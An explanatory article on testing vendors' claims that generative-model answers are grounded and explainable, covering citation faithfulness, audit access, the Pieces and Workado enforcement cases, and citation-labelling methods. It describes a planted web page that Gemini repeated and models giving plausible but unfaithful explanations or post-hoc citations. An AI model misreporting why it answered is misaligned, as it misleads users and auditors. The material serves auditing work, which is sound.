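# Evidence for grounding and explainability claims about generative models

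## What it means for an output to be grounded or explained

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or sound by continuing patterns learned from a very large body of examples. A large language model, the kind that produces text, writes an answer one word at a time, computing how probable each possible next word is and then picking one. Organisations use generative models to answer questions using their own documents, summarise records and help make decisions about people. Companies that sell these systems often describe the answers as "grounded" in sources and the decisions as "explainable". Both words have several meanings, and evidence that supports a claim in one sense can give no support to the same claim in another.

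Without retrieved documents, a language model answers from what it learned in training. That knowledge is spread across its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted, and the model consults no document as it writes. Researchers call this parametric memory. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a second source of information. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes it as a retriever, which finds relevant documents, coupled to a generator, which writes the answer. The software places the retrieved passages in the prompt beside the user's question. The model can still use its parametric memory, so an answer can come from either source, and the text may look the same in both cases.

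Schreieder, Schopf and Färber point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that standard RAG does not supply citations; a developer has to add a way to refer back to the passages. In some systems, the model writes the citation markers along with the answer. In others, the model writes the answer first, and the software then looks for documents to attach to it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this second kind of citation unfaithful by design, because the attached document played no part in producing the answer.

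### Four questions behind one word

A buyer who asks whether an answer is grounded may want to know whether the statement is true, whether the cited source supports it, whether the model used that source, or whether the source is reliable.

Vendors' manuals mostly use "grounded" to mean supported by a given source. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* requires the given texts to fully support every claim in the answer. It treats each sentence as one claim, so a sentence that names Google's founders correctly but gets the founding year wrong counts as ungrounded. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* defines grounding as being "factually accurate based on the source", which combines truth and support. In its example, the source says Tokyo is the capital of Japan, so the answer "London" fails. By the same test, "London" would be grounded if the source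 said London was the capital. Strictness also varies. One AWS setting lowers an answer's score for reasonable inferences and another is designed to allow for reasoning, so the same response can score differently under each.

Google's and AWS's checks only compare an answer with a source, so neither can detect what a model used to produce the answer. Google's check accepts any text, including text a person wrote, and one version of the AWS check runs without calling a model.

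An output can be supported by a source, and drawn from that source, and still be false. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that does not exist. According to his account, quoted in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Google's Gemini app was repeating the claim within a day. The page supported Gemini's answer, and Gemini almost certainly used the page, since the claim appeared nowhere else, but Germain had made the claim up. Schneier's title refers to training data, but Futurism explains that the trick works on the searches that chatbots run when their training holds no answer.

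Source reliability and support for the answer also fail separately at scale. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) scored 761,495 citations in answers from ten search-equipped models. The answer distorted the source in 30.6% of them, and 27.1% pointed to a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable source for only 8.0% of its citations but distorted the source in 42.3%, while a Claude Haiku model chose an unsuitable source for 30.1% and distorted the source in 12.3%. Suitability was judged by the kind of publisher, which is only a rough guide to whether a given page is right, but a buyer can still infer very little about one rate from a vendor's report of the other.

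### The capital of Germany

The distinction between support and use is the hardest to see. Wallat and colleagues illustrate it with a question that most models can answer unaided, "What is the capital of Germany?" The retriever supplies two documents. Document 1 states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and Document 2 states that Berlin has the best night-life.

If the model takes its answer from document 1 and cites it, the source supports the statement and the model used the source, as most people assume when they see a citation. But the model could also produce the answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then cite document 1 because it agrees. The source would still support the statement, but the model would not have used it to produce the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

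A model can also use a document that does not support what it wrote. If the night-life page made the model more likely to write "Berlin" and the model cited it, the citation would identify a real influence, but a reader would find nothing about capitals on the page. Last, the model may answer from memory and cite document 2 merely because it contains the word "Berlin", in which case the citation neither supports the statement nor shows where it came from.

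An auditor who reads the answer and opens the documents can pick out the citations to document 2, but can't tell apart the two cases that cite document 1 because they are identical on the page.

Whether a model took its answer from the source it cites may not matter to someone who checks that one statement against a reliable source, but it matters for the answers nobody checks. If a company changes its refund policy and updates the document, a model that reads the document will give the new terms, while a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old terms and cite the new document for them. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) observes that when a system picks the citation after the answer, the two agree by construction, so their agreement is poor evidence of where the answer came from.

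Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation in terms of a statement *s*, the set *A* of documents that the system retrieved, and the cited document *a*. The citation is faithful if *a* belongs to *A*, supports *s*, and had a causal effect on *s*. Support is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Testing the causal condition requires changing or removing the document, asking again, and comparing the answers. *ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores whether the answer matches a known correct one, whether the cited titles match the expected ones, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

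### Kinds of explanation

A citation is one of several things that vendors offer as an explanation. Another is the self-explanation, which is text the model generates about why it answered as it did. This includes the chain of thought, the written working that many models produce before an answer. Software can also highlight the words or form fields in the input that most influenced the result. Researchers with access to the network can try to describe its internal mechanism by tracing which computations led to the output.

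The kinds overlap, since Wallat and colleagues class a citation that the model writes along with its answer as a special type of self-explanation. Such a citation shares the weakness of other self-explanations. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no record of its own computations to consult.

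Researchers have not agreed on what an explanation is. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) describe different kinds, including the counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change to the input that would have altered the outcome. They used a language model to sort 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences and found a formal definition of the goal in only 11%. A promise of "explainable decisions" in a contract is therefore vague unless the contract specifies the kind of explanation and the question it answers.

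The plausibility and faithfulness of an explanation need separate evidence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls an explanation plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the output. If a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode but writes that the income was too low, its explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would cite the postcode.

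Plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a medical explanation full of technical terms may persuade a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. They also cite studies in which people often found self-explanations persuasive when the model's answer was wrong. High user satisfaction scores are therefore evidence only of plausibility.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because it may be impossible for any explanation to meet a yes-or-no standard. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that no single test captures all of faithfulness, so a method can pass one test and fail another. A faithful explanation also isn't necessarily useful. For example, an applicant can't act on "You would have been accepted if you were younger," even if it describes the model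 perfectly.

In software, "faithfulness" often means support from a source text. Ragas' *Faithfulness*, the manual page for a widely used RAG testing tool, defines the score as the number of claims in the answer that the retrieved text supports, divided by the total number of claims in the answer. In its example, the retrieved text says that Albert Einstein was a German-born physicist, born on 14 March 1879. An answer that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879 contains two claims, one of which is supported, so it scores 0.5. The score does not measure how the model arrived at either claim.

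The confusion has spread. Databricks lists "Faithfulness" and "ResponseGroundedness" scores that measure almost the same kind of support. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), a research paper, calls missing support a "faithfulness gap". An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives the support formula but describes the metric as measuring whether explanations reflect the true factors behind an output, which the formula cannot do.

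Red Hat advises users that correct answers with low "faithfulness" scores indicate a model drawing on its training. That is a fair inference, though a scoring error would produce the same pattern. A high score doesn't show that the model drew on the supplied documents, because a model that answers from its training and then finds text to support the answer (post-rationalization) would also score high. When a vendor reports 95% faithfulness, readers should first ask for the formula used to calculate it.

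### What an auditor can reach

The questions an auditor can answer depend on what the vendor provides. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the investigator has only inputs and outputs, which is the usual position of an outside regulator. Grey-box access adds logs, prompts and the store of retrieved documents, which a company that deploys someone else's model will normally hold. White-box access adds the weights and training data, which belong to the model's owner.

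| Access | Is the statement true, and is the source reliable? | Does the source support the statement? | Did the model use the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Yes, with the help of independent records | Yes, if the auditor can open the cited source | Only by experiment, if the auditor can alter the documents and ask again |
| Logs with the retrieved passages | Same as above | Yes, against the exact text that the model received | In part: the log shows whether the passage reached the model, and a replay with the passage altered tests its influence |
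| Model weights | Weights add nothing | Weights add nothing | Better: the auditor can also measure how the passage shifts the model's word probabilities, and test accounts of internal mechanism |

In practice, access is less complete than this. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mention investigators who have the logs but not the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), or transcripts but not the document store. An investigator with the weights but not the retrieved passages could not reconstruct a particular answer. When investigators have only outputs, the provider may also update the model without telling them, after which earlier results no longer repeat. Outsiders often have access only to outputs, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and the developer decides whether they get more.

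An auditor who wants the logs and the retrieved passages should ask for them by name rather than request "grey-box" access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) use that term for a partial view of the model's internals, such as the activity of its artificial neurons.

### Three statistics

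Audits use samples, and a confidence interval shows how far chance in the sampling may have moved the result. If 20 of 200 randomly chosen citations lack support, the rate is 10%, and the 95% interval runs from about 6.6% to 14.9%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate for about 95 of every 100 samples. If 200 of 2,000 citations lack support, the interval narrows to between 8.8% and 11.4%. The interval covers only sampling error, so it doesn't correct for pages that couldn't be read. Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58.3% of the web addresses that their models cited, and forums were especially hard to reach.

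Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond chance. If *p* is the share of items on which they agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Suppose two reviewers each mark 90% of citations as supported. They would agree on 82% of citations by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so if they actually agree on 88%, kappa is only 0.33.

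The correction for chance agreement is smaller when the two labels are equally common. Abbas and colleagues had three people judge whether answers came from the passages or from memory, using a set with equal numbers of each. Pairs of judges agreed on 75% to 81% of items, with kappas of 0.49 to 0.60. The automated judge that Seo and colleagues used reached 0.79 to 0.88 against the majority view of human annotators, but on different and probably easier questions.

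Abbas and colleagues tested whether a standard support checker, which scores how well a cited passage backs a claim, could distinguish claims a model took from the passages from claims it wrote from memory. On one model, the checker's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.532, with a 95% interval from 0.415 to 0.646. AUROC is the probability that the score correctly orders a randomly chosen pair of claims, one of each kind, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Because the interval includes 0.5, the checker may have done no better than chance, although it may have had a weak ability to tell the claims apart.

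AUROC also does not reflect how rare the failures are. The best signal in the same study averaged 0.79, but Abbas and colleagues judged it too inaccurate to act on because claims from memory were a small minority and it would raise too many false alarms.

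## Restating a vendor's claim so that it can be tested

An auditor cannot test the claim that a system is "highly accurate", because the phrase sets no threshold. The auditor first has to rewrite it as a claim that a possible result could refute. Claims that contain numbers also need rewriting. Pieces Technologies sold software that drafted summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment from their records for staff to use. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination here is a statement that the model made up and that the patient's record does not support.

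### What the Pieces figure left out

The company's publicity gave more than one rate. When Pieces Technologies (2023) announced its millionth summary, the press release gave a "hallucination rate" of "<.001" in its opening lines and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% further down. Both figures mean less than 1 in 1,000, although the first seems to cover all hallucinations and the second only severe ones. The rate that Texas officials later objected to, 1 per 100,000, is 0.001%, which has the same digits as the figure in the opening lines plus a percent sign. A million summaries could contain up to 1,000 severe errors at the earlier rate and up to 10 at the later one. The software may have improved, but a reader would need dates and test results to know.

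The advertised rate also lacked a unit, so Pieces might have counted errors, summaries with at least one error, or patients with at least one bad summary. The million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries each. If 1,000 severe errors had each affected a different patient, they would have appeared in 0.1% of summaries but affected about 1.4% of patients. Counting single statements would have made the same errors look much rarer, since a summary contains many statements. The press release compared its rate with studies that found serious factual errors in as many as 10% of patients' medical records. Those two percentages can't be compared, because a patient's record builds up over years and a summary is one short document.

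The word "severe" also needs a definition. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is again 1 per 100,000. Neither "severe" nor "critical" makes clear whether a wrong dose would count. A company can lower its severe rate by moving an error into a milder grade, without improving a single summary, so an auditor needs the written grading rule, with examples from near the boundary. Abridge, which sells software that drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients, acknowledges that many claims in such notes are borderline "reasonable inferences". If a record lists metformin, a common diabetes drug, and the summary adds that the patient has diabetes, reviewers need a rule for whether that is an error.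 They also need a separate count of omissions, because a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy may contain no hallucination.

The result also depends on who looked for errors, and at what stage. In the same press release, a hospital's chief medical officer cited how few edits clinicians had made to the summaries. Edits show only the errors that a busy reader noticed and corrected, so a reviewer who compares each statement with the record will probably find more. Abridge's software revises its own first drafts before a clinician sees them, so an error rate for such a product could describe the first draft, the text the clinician receives or the note the clinician signs.

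Pieces said that its error rate was "improving rapidly" and that it customised the output for each customer, so a rate measured for one version at one hospital may not hold for the next version or another hospital. The patients also ranged from those in maternity wards to those in intensive care, and the average error rate could be low even if the rate on the most complicated records was high.

With invented details in the gaps, the claim might read:

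> Version 4.2 made a severe error in fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the inpatient summaries it produced at hospitals A and B between January and March. A severe error is a statement that the patient's record contradicts or does not support, and that could cause lasting harm if a clinician acted on it. Two doctors who do not work for the vendor compared a random sample of unedited summaries with the full records. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval was below 1 in 100,000.

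Proving a rate this low would take hundreds of thousands of checked summaries, but disproving it could take far fewer. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 summaries would have about a 1% chance of containing a severe error. If the doctors found one, the vendor would have to argue that the auditor had been very unlucky or had misread the grading rule. The rule therefore has to be in writing before anyone reads the sample.

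### The Texas settlement

In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an agreement with Pieces, a company to which at least four major Texas hospitals had been sending patient data. His office said that its investigation had found deceptive claims about accuracy, "putting the public interest at risk". The law firm Manatt is more cautious. Its *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* says that the state "alleged" that the metrics were most likely inaccurate and deceptive, in violation of Texas consumer protection law.

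Pieces denied wrongdoing and said that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. In a statement that appears in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company accused the Attorney General of misrepresenting the agreement. Pieces said the agreement did not mention the safety of its products and dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates under its own severity scale.

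The agreement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which a company makes promises to the state about its future conduct. Pieces paid no fine. When Pieces advertises a metric, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to assess the product's performance. It must also tell hospital staff how much they should rely on the software.

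The settlement did not establish whether the advertised rate was right. The Attorney General's Office called the metrics likely inaccurate but announced no measured rate. Pieces argued that no industry-wide scale exists for grading hallucinations in hospital summaries, and that it had spent several years developing one. The lack of a shared scale is a fair reason for a company to write its own, but the company then has to publish it, since a hospital can't look up "severe" anywhere else.

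Smarter Technologies has since acquired Pieces and in 2025 put its note-taking technology into a new product, SmarterNotes, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas' Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches 'SmarterNotes' Clinical AI Solution*. According to Pieces, the assurance lasts five years, which takes it to 2029, but the Attorney General can rescind it on request after the first year. A hospital considering SmarterNotes should ask whether the assurance still binds the seller, and whether any error rate the seller quotes comes from the old software or the new.

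### Evidence before advertising

Texas required Pieces to disclose its method or hire an auditor, but disclosing a method doesn't make it a good one. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, addressed the quality of evidence in a 2025 case against Workado. The Arizona company had advertised its detector, which labels text as human or AI-generated, as 98% accurate. The resulting order covers only detectors of AI content, so it doesn't bind companies that sell grounded answers, but its standard of proof would suit almost any claim about an AI product's performance.

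The FTC alleged that the 98% claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated when Workado made it. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model was trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, but Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. On non-academic AI-generated text, the model was right about 53% of the time.

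The 53% figure, like the 98% figure, is unclear unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. The press release describes the test material as general-purpose content, while the analysis describes it as AI-generated text. If the analysis is right, 53% is the share of AI text that the tool caught, and it doesn't measure how often the tool flagged human writing. A detector that caught 53% of AI text and never flagged human writing would be right 76.5% of the time on an even mix of the two, well above the 50% expected from guessing but far below 98%.

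Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations and, according to the law firm Benesch, paid no penalty. The FTC issued the final order on 21 August 2025. Each later violation of the order could cost the company up to $53,088.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Workado from making claims about a detector's effectiveness without "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as "tests, analyses, research, studies, or other evidence" that draws on what professionals in the field know. Such work must "have been conducted and evaluated in an objective manner by qualified persons", using methods "generally accepted in the profession to yield accurate and reliable results". There must also be enough of it, it must be recent enough, and it must hold up against all the other relevant evidence, so a company can't rely on one favorable test and ignore three unfavorable ones.

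Workado must hold this evidence when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats the claim. Customers rely on a claim when they read it, and a company that tests the claim only afterwards was guessing when it published the number, even if the test confirms it. Having evidence at each repetition matters especially for software, because an update can make an earlier test irrelevant while the number stays on the website. An auditor can check this by comparing the dates when the claim first appeared, when the vendor ran the test, and when the vendor released the version now on sale.

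Under the timing rule, the FTC could object to Workado's claim without proving it false, since a lack of evidence at the time was enough. An auditor can likewise report that a vendor's claim is unsubstantiated without measuring the true rate.

Auditors can usefully ask any vendor for the records that Workado must keep. These include the test protocol, every amendment to it, and the reasons for choosing those methods and metrics. Amendments matter because a company that changes its metric after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the product look good. Workado must also keep the test data, with documents showing where the data came from and how many examples of each kind it contains. It must record how it kept training data out of the test data, since a model may do well on examples it has already seen. It must document why the test data suits the product's expected uses, and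 the FTC said the 98% claim failed on this point. The statistical records include preliminary analyses and confusion matrices. A confusion matrix is a table showing how many items of each true kind the tool put under each label, so it would make clear what the 53% measured.

Workado must also keep copies of its advertisements and, for five years after it last makes a claim, any evidence that casts doubt on that claim, including failed tests and customer complaints. A vendor not under such an order may have discarded these records or may not volunteer them, so an auditor should ask specifically for unfavourable results.

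The order does not require outside testing. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tools for third-party testing. The FTC declined, replying that evidence "can include independent testing" but that the order was adequate. The published analysis had said that Workado would have to post a summary of the evidence on its web pages, but the final order does not require this. A buyer who wants to see the evidence therefore has to ask for it, preferably before signing a contract. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), which the law firm Crowell & Moring published when the FTC proposed the order, observed that standards of evidence for AI performance claims were still developing.

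### Enforcement in 2026

US regulators have continued to pursue false claims about AI products. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen such FTC cases begun in 2025, many over claims made to other businesses. Vendors must have evidence for their claims even when the customer is a company with its own technical staff, as buyers of document-answering software usually are.

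Most claims in the 2026 cases were cruder than a disputed error rate. In January, the FTC resolved a case against Growth Cave, which had promised software that would "automate nearly 100%" of setting up and running an online course. According to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026), the FTC said that users had to upload advertisements, set appointments and enter messages by hand. Air AI, accused of deceiving small businesses about growth, earnings and refunds, accepted an $18 million judgment. CFO Dive reports that its operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest. In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 to settle allegations that they deceived customers about "Active Listening", an AI-powered marketing service.

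None of these cases was about whether citations supported an answer or whether an explanation was faithful. An earlier case comes closer because the product generated text. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and BABL AI's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* reports that the company had not tested whether its chatbot's work matched that of a licensed lawyer. A vendor that compares its product with a professional needs to test the product's work against a professional's.

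A policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 would not fill the gap. According to Inside Privacy (2026), it targets companies that secretly steer a model's output towards aims users would not expect, such as ideological ones. The FTC says errors caused by the technology's limits generally don't raise the same concern, so a chatbot's wrong citation would be unlikely to count as deception under the proposal. A company that advertises a specific citation accuracy would still need evidence for the number.

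Fleischaker reports that the National Advertising Division, an advertising self-regulator whose decisions lack the force of law, has criticised productivity claims that rest on users' perceptions instead of measurements. An explainability claim based on a survey in which 90% of users find a system's explanations helpful has the same weakness, because the survey measures only how plausible the explanations seem.

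### Three common claims, rewritten

The restated Pieces claim works as a pattern for others. For each restated claim below, the auditor still has to fill in the questions or cases, the software version, the period and the judges. The 5% limit is an example, and the buyer should choose a limit according to the harm an error would do.

| Sales claim | Testable version | Result that would refute it |
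|---|---|---|
| "Answers are supported by the cited source" | Taking each statement with each source it cites as one pair, the source fails to support the statement in at most 5% of pairs. | The whole 95% interval for the unsupported-citation rate lies above 5%. |
| "Answers come only from your documents" | The system states a fact only if a document in the customer's collection supplied it. | The system still states the fact after the auditor removes every document that contains it. |
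| "The system explains its decisions" | The stated reasons include every factor, from an agreed list, whose change alone would reverse the decision. | Changing one factor on the list reverses the decision, and the explanation never mentioned it. |

A sample can also leave the first claim undecided. If 20 of 200 sampled pairs are unsupported, the interval is 6.6% to 14.9%, which refutes a promise of at most 5% and supports a promise of at most 20%, but doesn't settle a promise of at most 10%. By the standard in the Workado order, an undecided claim counts against the vendor, because the vendor should have had the evidence before making it. The auditor should also count statements with no citation, since a system could reach a low rate by citing only its easiest statements. The auditor also needs to decide in advance how to treat pages that won't open, because dropping them without comment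 benefits a vendor that cites sources nobody can read.

The second claim can't be literally true, because a model needs its training to read the documents and write a sentence. Even if the claim is restricted to facts, one confirmed exception refutes the word "only". The auditor has to be sure that no other document, including an old copy or an email attachment, contains the same fact. Passing such a test doesn't prove the claim, since the model may rely on its training for questions the auditor didn't ask. A careful vendor would promise a rate instead, for example that the system declines to answer at least 98% of test questions whose answers are missing from the collection. Some vendors mean only that every statement has support somewhere in the documents, in which case the auditor should test for that support.

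The third claim is the vaguest, and a vendor may resist restating it. The version in the table suits decisions about people, such as loan approvals, where the inputs are separate facts that an auditor can change one at a time. If the system gives low income as the reason for a refusal but approves the loan when the auditor changes only the postcode, the explanation left out a factor that mattered. Because many models give different answers to the same input, the auditor must first resubmit the unchanged application several times to see how often the decision changes.

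The reverse test is harder to interpret. If the auditor raises the income and the system still refuses, the stated reason may have been false, or the applicant may also have had too much debt, with either reason enough for a refusal. Changing all the stated reasons together gives a clearer result, because if the system still refuses, the explanation was at best incomplete. The vendor and the auditor should agree beforehand how large each change will be, because an income of ten million would probably get almost any application approved.

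## Checking by hand whether cited sources support the statements

A vendor may promise that at most 5% of citations fail to support their statements, but someone still has to read each cited source and decide whether it supports the statement. Two careful readers can disagree, so an auditor needs a fixed test for support and a procedure that another team could repeat.

### The "according to" test

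Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a test called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). A statement *s* passes if an ordinary reader of the source *P* is willing to say, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". Like the vendors' grounding checks, the test does not assess whether *s* is true.

The test works only on a statement that makes sense on its own. In one of their examples, a chatbot says that George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user asks how old he was at the time, and the chatbot replies, "He was 25 years old." The statement to check is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. It has to include the album as well as his name, because he was 25 for only one year. The meaning of a statement can also depend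 on the date of the answer, as in "George Harrison died over 15 years ago."

A page that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date passes, because a reader can work out his age from them. A harder case is a page that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, cited for the statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these films are the trilogy and assume that all the times are for the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to apply the test strictly, and to reject a statement that left out important context or changed even a slight detail. An auditor should also write down how much arithmetic and background knowledge annotators may use, or annotators with different training will label the same statement and source differently.

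### From the query to the label

The audit starts with real user questions drawn at random from the system's logs, because a vendor's demonstration questions are probably ones the system answers well. Filtering real questions also changes the result. In *CryptoAnalystBench*, Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026) sorted about 2,000 cryptocurrency questions from users into groups and cut them to 198, dropping near-duplicates and basic questions that a model could answer without looking anything up. The 198 make a good hard test, but customers also ask easy questions, so they would probably see a different failure rate.

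An auditor without access to the logs has to write the questions. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested legal research tools in *Hallucination-Free?* and publicly registered their questions before the tests began, so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only the ones the tools got wrong.

The auditor puts each question to the system in a new conversation and saves the complete answer, the time, the product version and a copy of every cited source as it stood that day. Saving only a link is less reliable because, as *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) points out, a system can cite the right passage of a document that someone later overwrites. The paper's specification for AI record-keeping includes the source's version and a content hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file.

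Next, the auditor splits the answer into statements and rewrites each one to make sense alone, keeping the original wording beside it in case the rewriting changed the meaning. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, treated each sentence as one statement. They dropped questions to the user and the system's remarks about itself, but kept everything about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because some readers may not know what others find obvious.

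Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at this stage and asked annotators whether they understood the statement. They found that hiding the source was crucial for keeping annotators strict, because a reader who can see the source can unknowingly use it to fill gaps in a vague statement.

Before judging support, the annotator checks that the source exists and that the link leads to it. In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, two reviewers sorted citations into four groups, based on whether the source was real or the link led to a page other than the one named, and whether that source or page contained the information. A wrong label on a useful page is a less serious fault than an invented source, so the auditor should count them separately. Pages that won't open also need their own count.

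The annotator then reads the source and labels the pair. Liu and colleagues used full, partial and no support, and counted a page that contradicted the whole statement as no support. A separate "contradicted" label is worth adding because a contradiction means that either the answer or the source is wrong, while an irrelevant page only leaves the reader without evidence. If a statement has several citations, the annotator judges each one alone and then all of them together. Liu and colleagues also had annotators paste in the shortest passage that justified a label of full or partial support, which lets a second person check the label quickly.

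Rashkin and colleagues let annotators set aside any source that only a specialist could follow. Doing the same in an audit of a legal or medical product would discard most of the material, so such an audit needs lawyers or clinicians as annotators.

Two people should label each pair without seeing each other's labels or, ideally, knowing which product wrote the answer. The auditor calculates their agreement before they discuss the labels, and a third person then settles the differences. An auditor can reduce the labelling by having only some answers checked more than once. Liu and colleagues had most answers labelled once and gave 250 to three annotators, who agreed in more than 82% of pairwise comparisons. Rashkin and colleagues used five annotators for each item and took a majority vote. They also ran a pilot of 50 to 100 items in which annotators had to explain every label in writing,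 and used the explanations to improve the instructions. If an auditor changes a rule after the pilot, someone has to relabel the earlier items.

### Citation recall and precision

Liu and colleagues turned the labels into two scores:

> Citation recall = statements that their citations, taken together, fully support ÷ all statements that need support
>
> Citation precision = (*F* + *J*) ÷ *N*

*N* is the number of citations, and *F* is the number that fully support their statement on their own. When no single citation fully supports a statement but several together do, *J* counts those that each support part of it. Without *J*, a system would score lower for correctly combining two documents.

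Suppose that a staff assistant answers a question about parental leave with five statements and six citations to documents A to E.

| Statement | What the cited documents say | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employees get 16 weeks of parental leave at full pay. | A: the leave lasts 16 weeks. B: parental leave is at full pay. | A partial, B partial, together full |
| 2. They must apply eight weeks before the leave starts. | A: gives the eight-week rule. C: covers only sick leave. | A full, C none |
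| 3. They can split the leave into two blocks, and part-time staff qualify after six months. | D: allows two blocks and does not mention part-time staff. | D partial |
| 4. Managers must reply within 10 days. | E: managers have 20 days to reply. | E contradicted |
| 5. The company can refuse a request in a busy period. | No citation | None |

The citations fully support statements 1 and 2, so recall is 2/5, or 40%. One citation gives full support alone (A for statement 2) and two do so jointly (A and B for statement 1), so precision is 3/6, or 50%, and the unsupported-citation rate is the remaining 50%. An auditor who gave no credit for joint support would report a precision of 1/6, or 17%, from the same labels.

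Recall and precision detect different faults. A system that attached every document to every statement could have high recall but very low precision. A system that provided a citation only for its safest statement would have perfect precision, but its recall in a five-statement answer would be 20%.

Splitting the statements changes both scores. Statements 1 and 3 each contain two facts, so an auditor could count seven statements. Four of the seven have full support, which raises recall from 40% to 57%. Precision depends on how the auditor assigns citations to the halves. If both halves of statement 1 keep both citations, four of nine pairs show support and precision falls to 44%. If the auditor gives A to the first half and B to the second, there are seven pairs and precision is 57%. An auditor who scored the whole answer as one unit would fail it.

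The size of the cited passage also affects the scores. Suppose that A to E are pages of one long handbook, and that the assistant cites the whole handbook once for each of the first four statements. If the rule about part-time staff appears elsewhere in the handbook, statement 3 now passes. Recall becomes 60% and precision 75%, although the answer hasn't changed and the reader has far more text to search. Very small passages cause the opposite problem. A sentence such as "Applications must arrive eight weeks before then" supports nothing unless the reader can also see the sentence that explains "then".

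Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with four models in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* They gave each model a complete document cut into pieces of between one and 32 sentences and asked it to cite the pieces, then compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. Scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, were lowest with pieces of one or two sentences and usually peaked at four to eight. Piece length also changed which model ranked first. For statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, a small Llama model scored 0.536 with two-sentence pieces and a much larger Llama model scored 0.398, but the larger model scored higher with four-sentence pieces. An automated judge did the scoring and matched human labels exactly 81% of the time, so small differences may not be real, but the gap with two-sentence pieces is large. A buyer comparing two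 vendors' scores should check that both systems cite passages of similar length.

### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues asked each of four search engines that generated answers with citations 1,450 questions. The questions included past Google searches, new posts on Reddit and essay topics from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Thirty-four crowd workers who had passed a qualification test labelled the answers.

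| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% |

YouChat often gave no citations, which lowers the average recall. The other three systems have an average recall of 65%. NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the questions, while the others answered nearly all of them.

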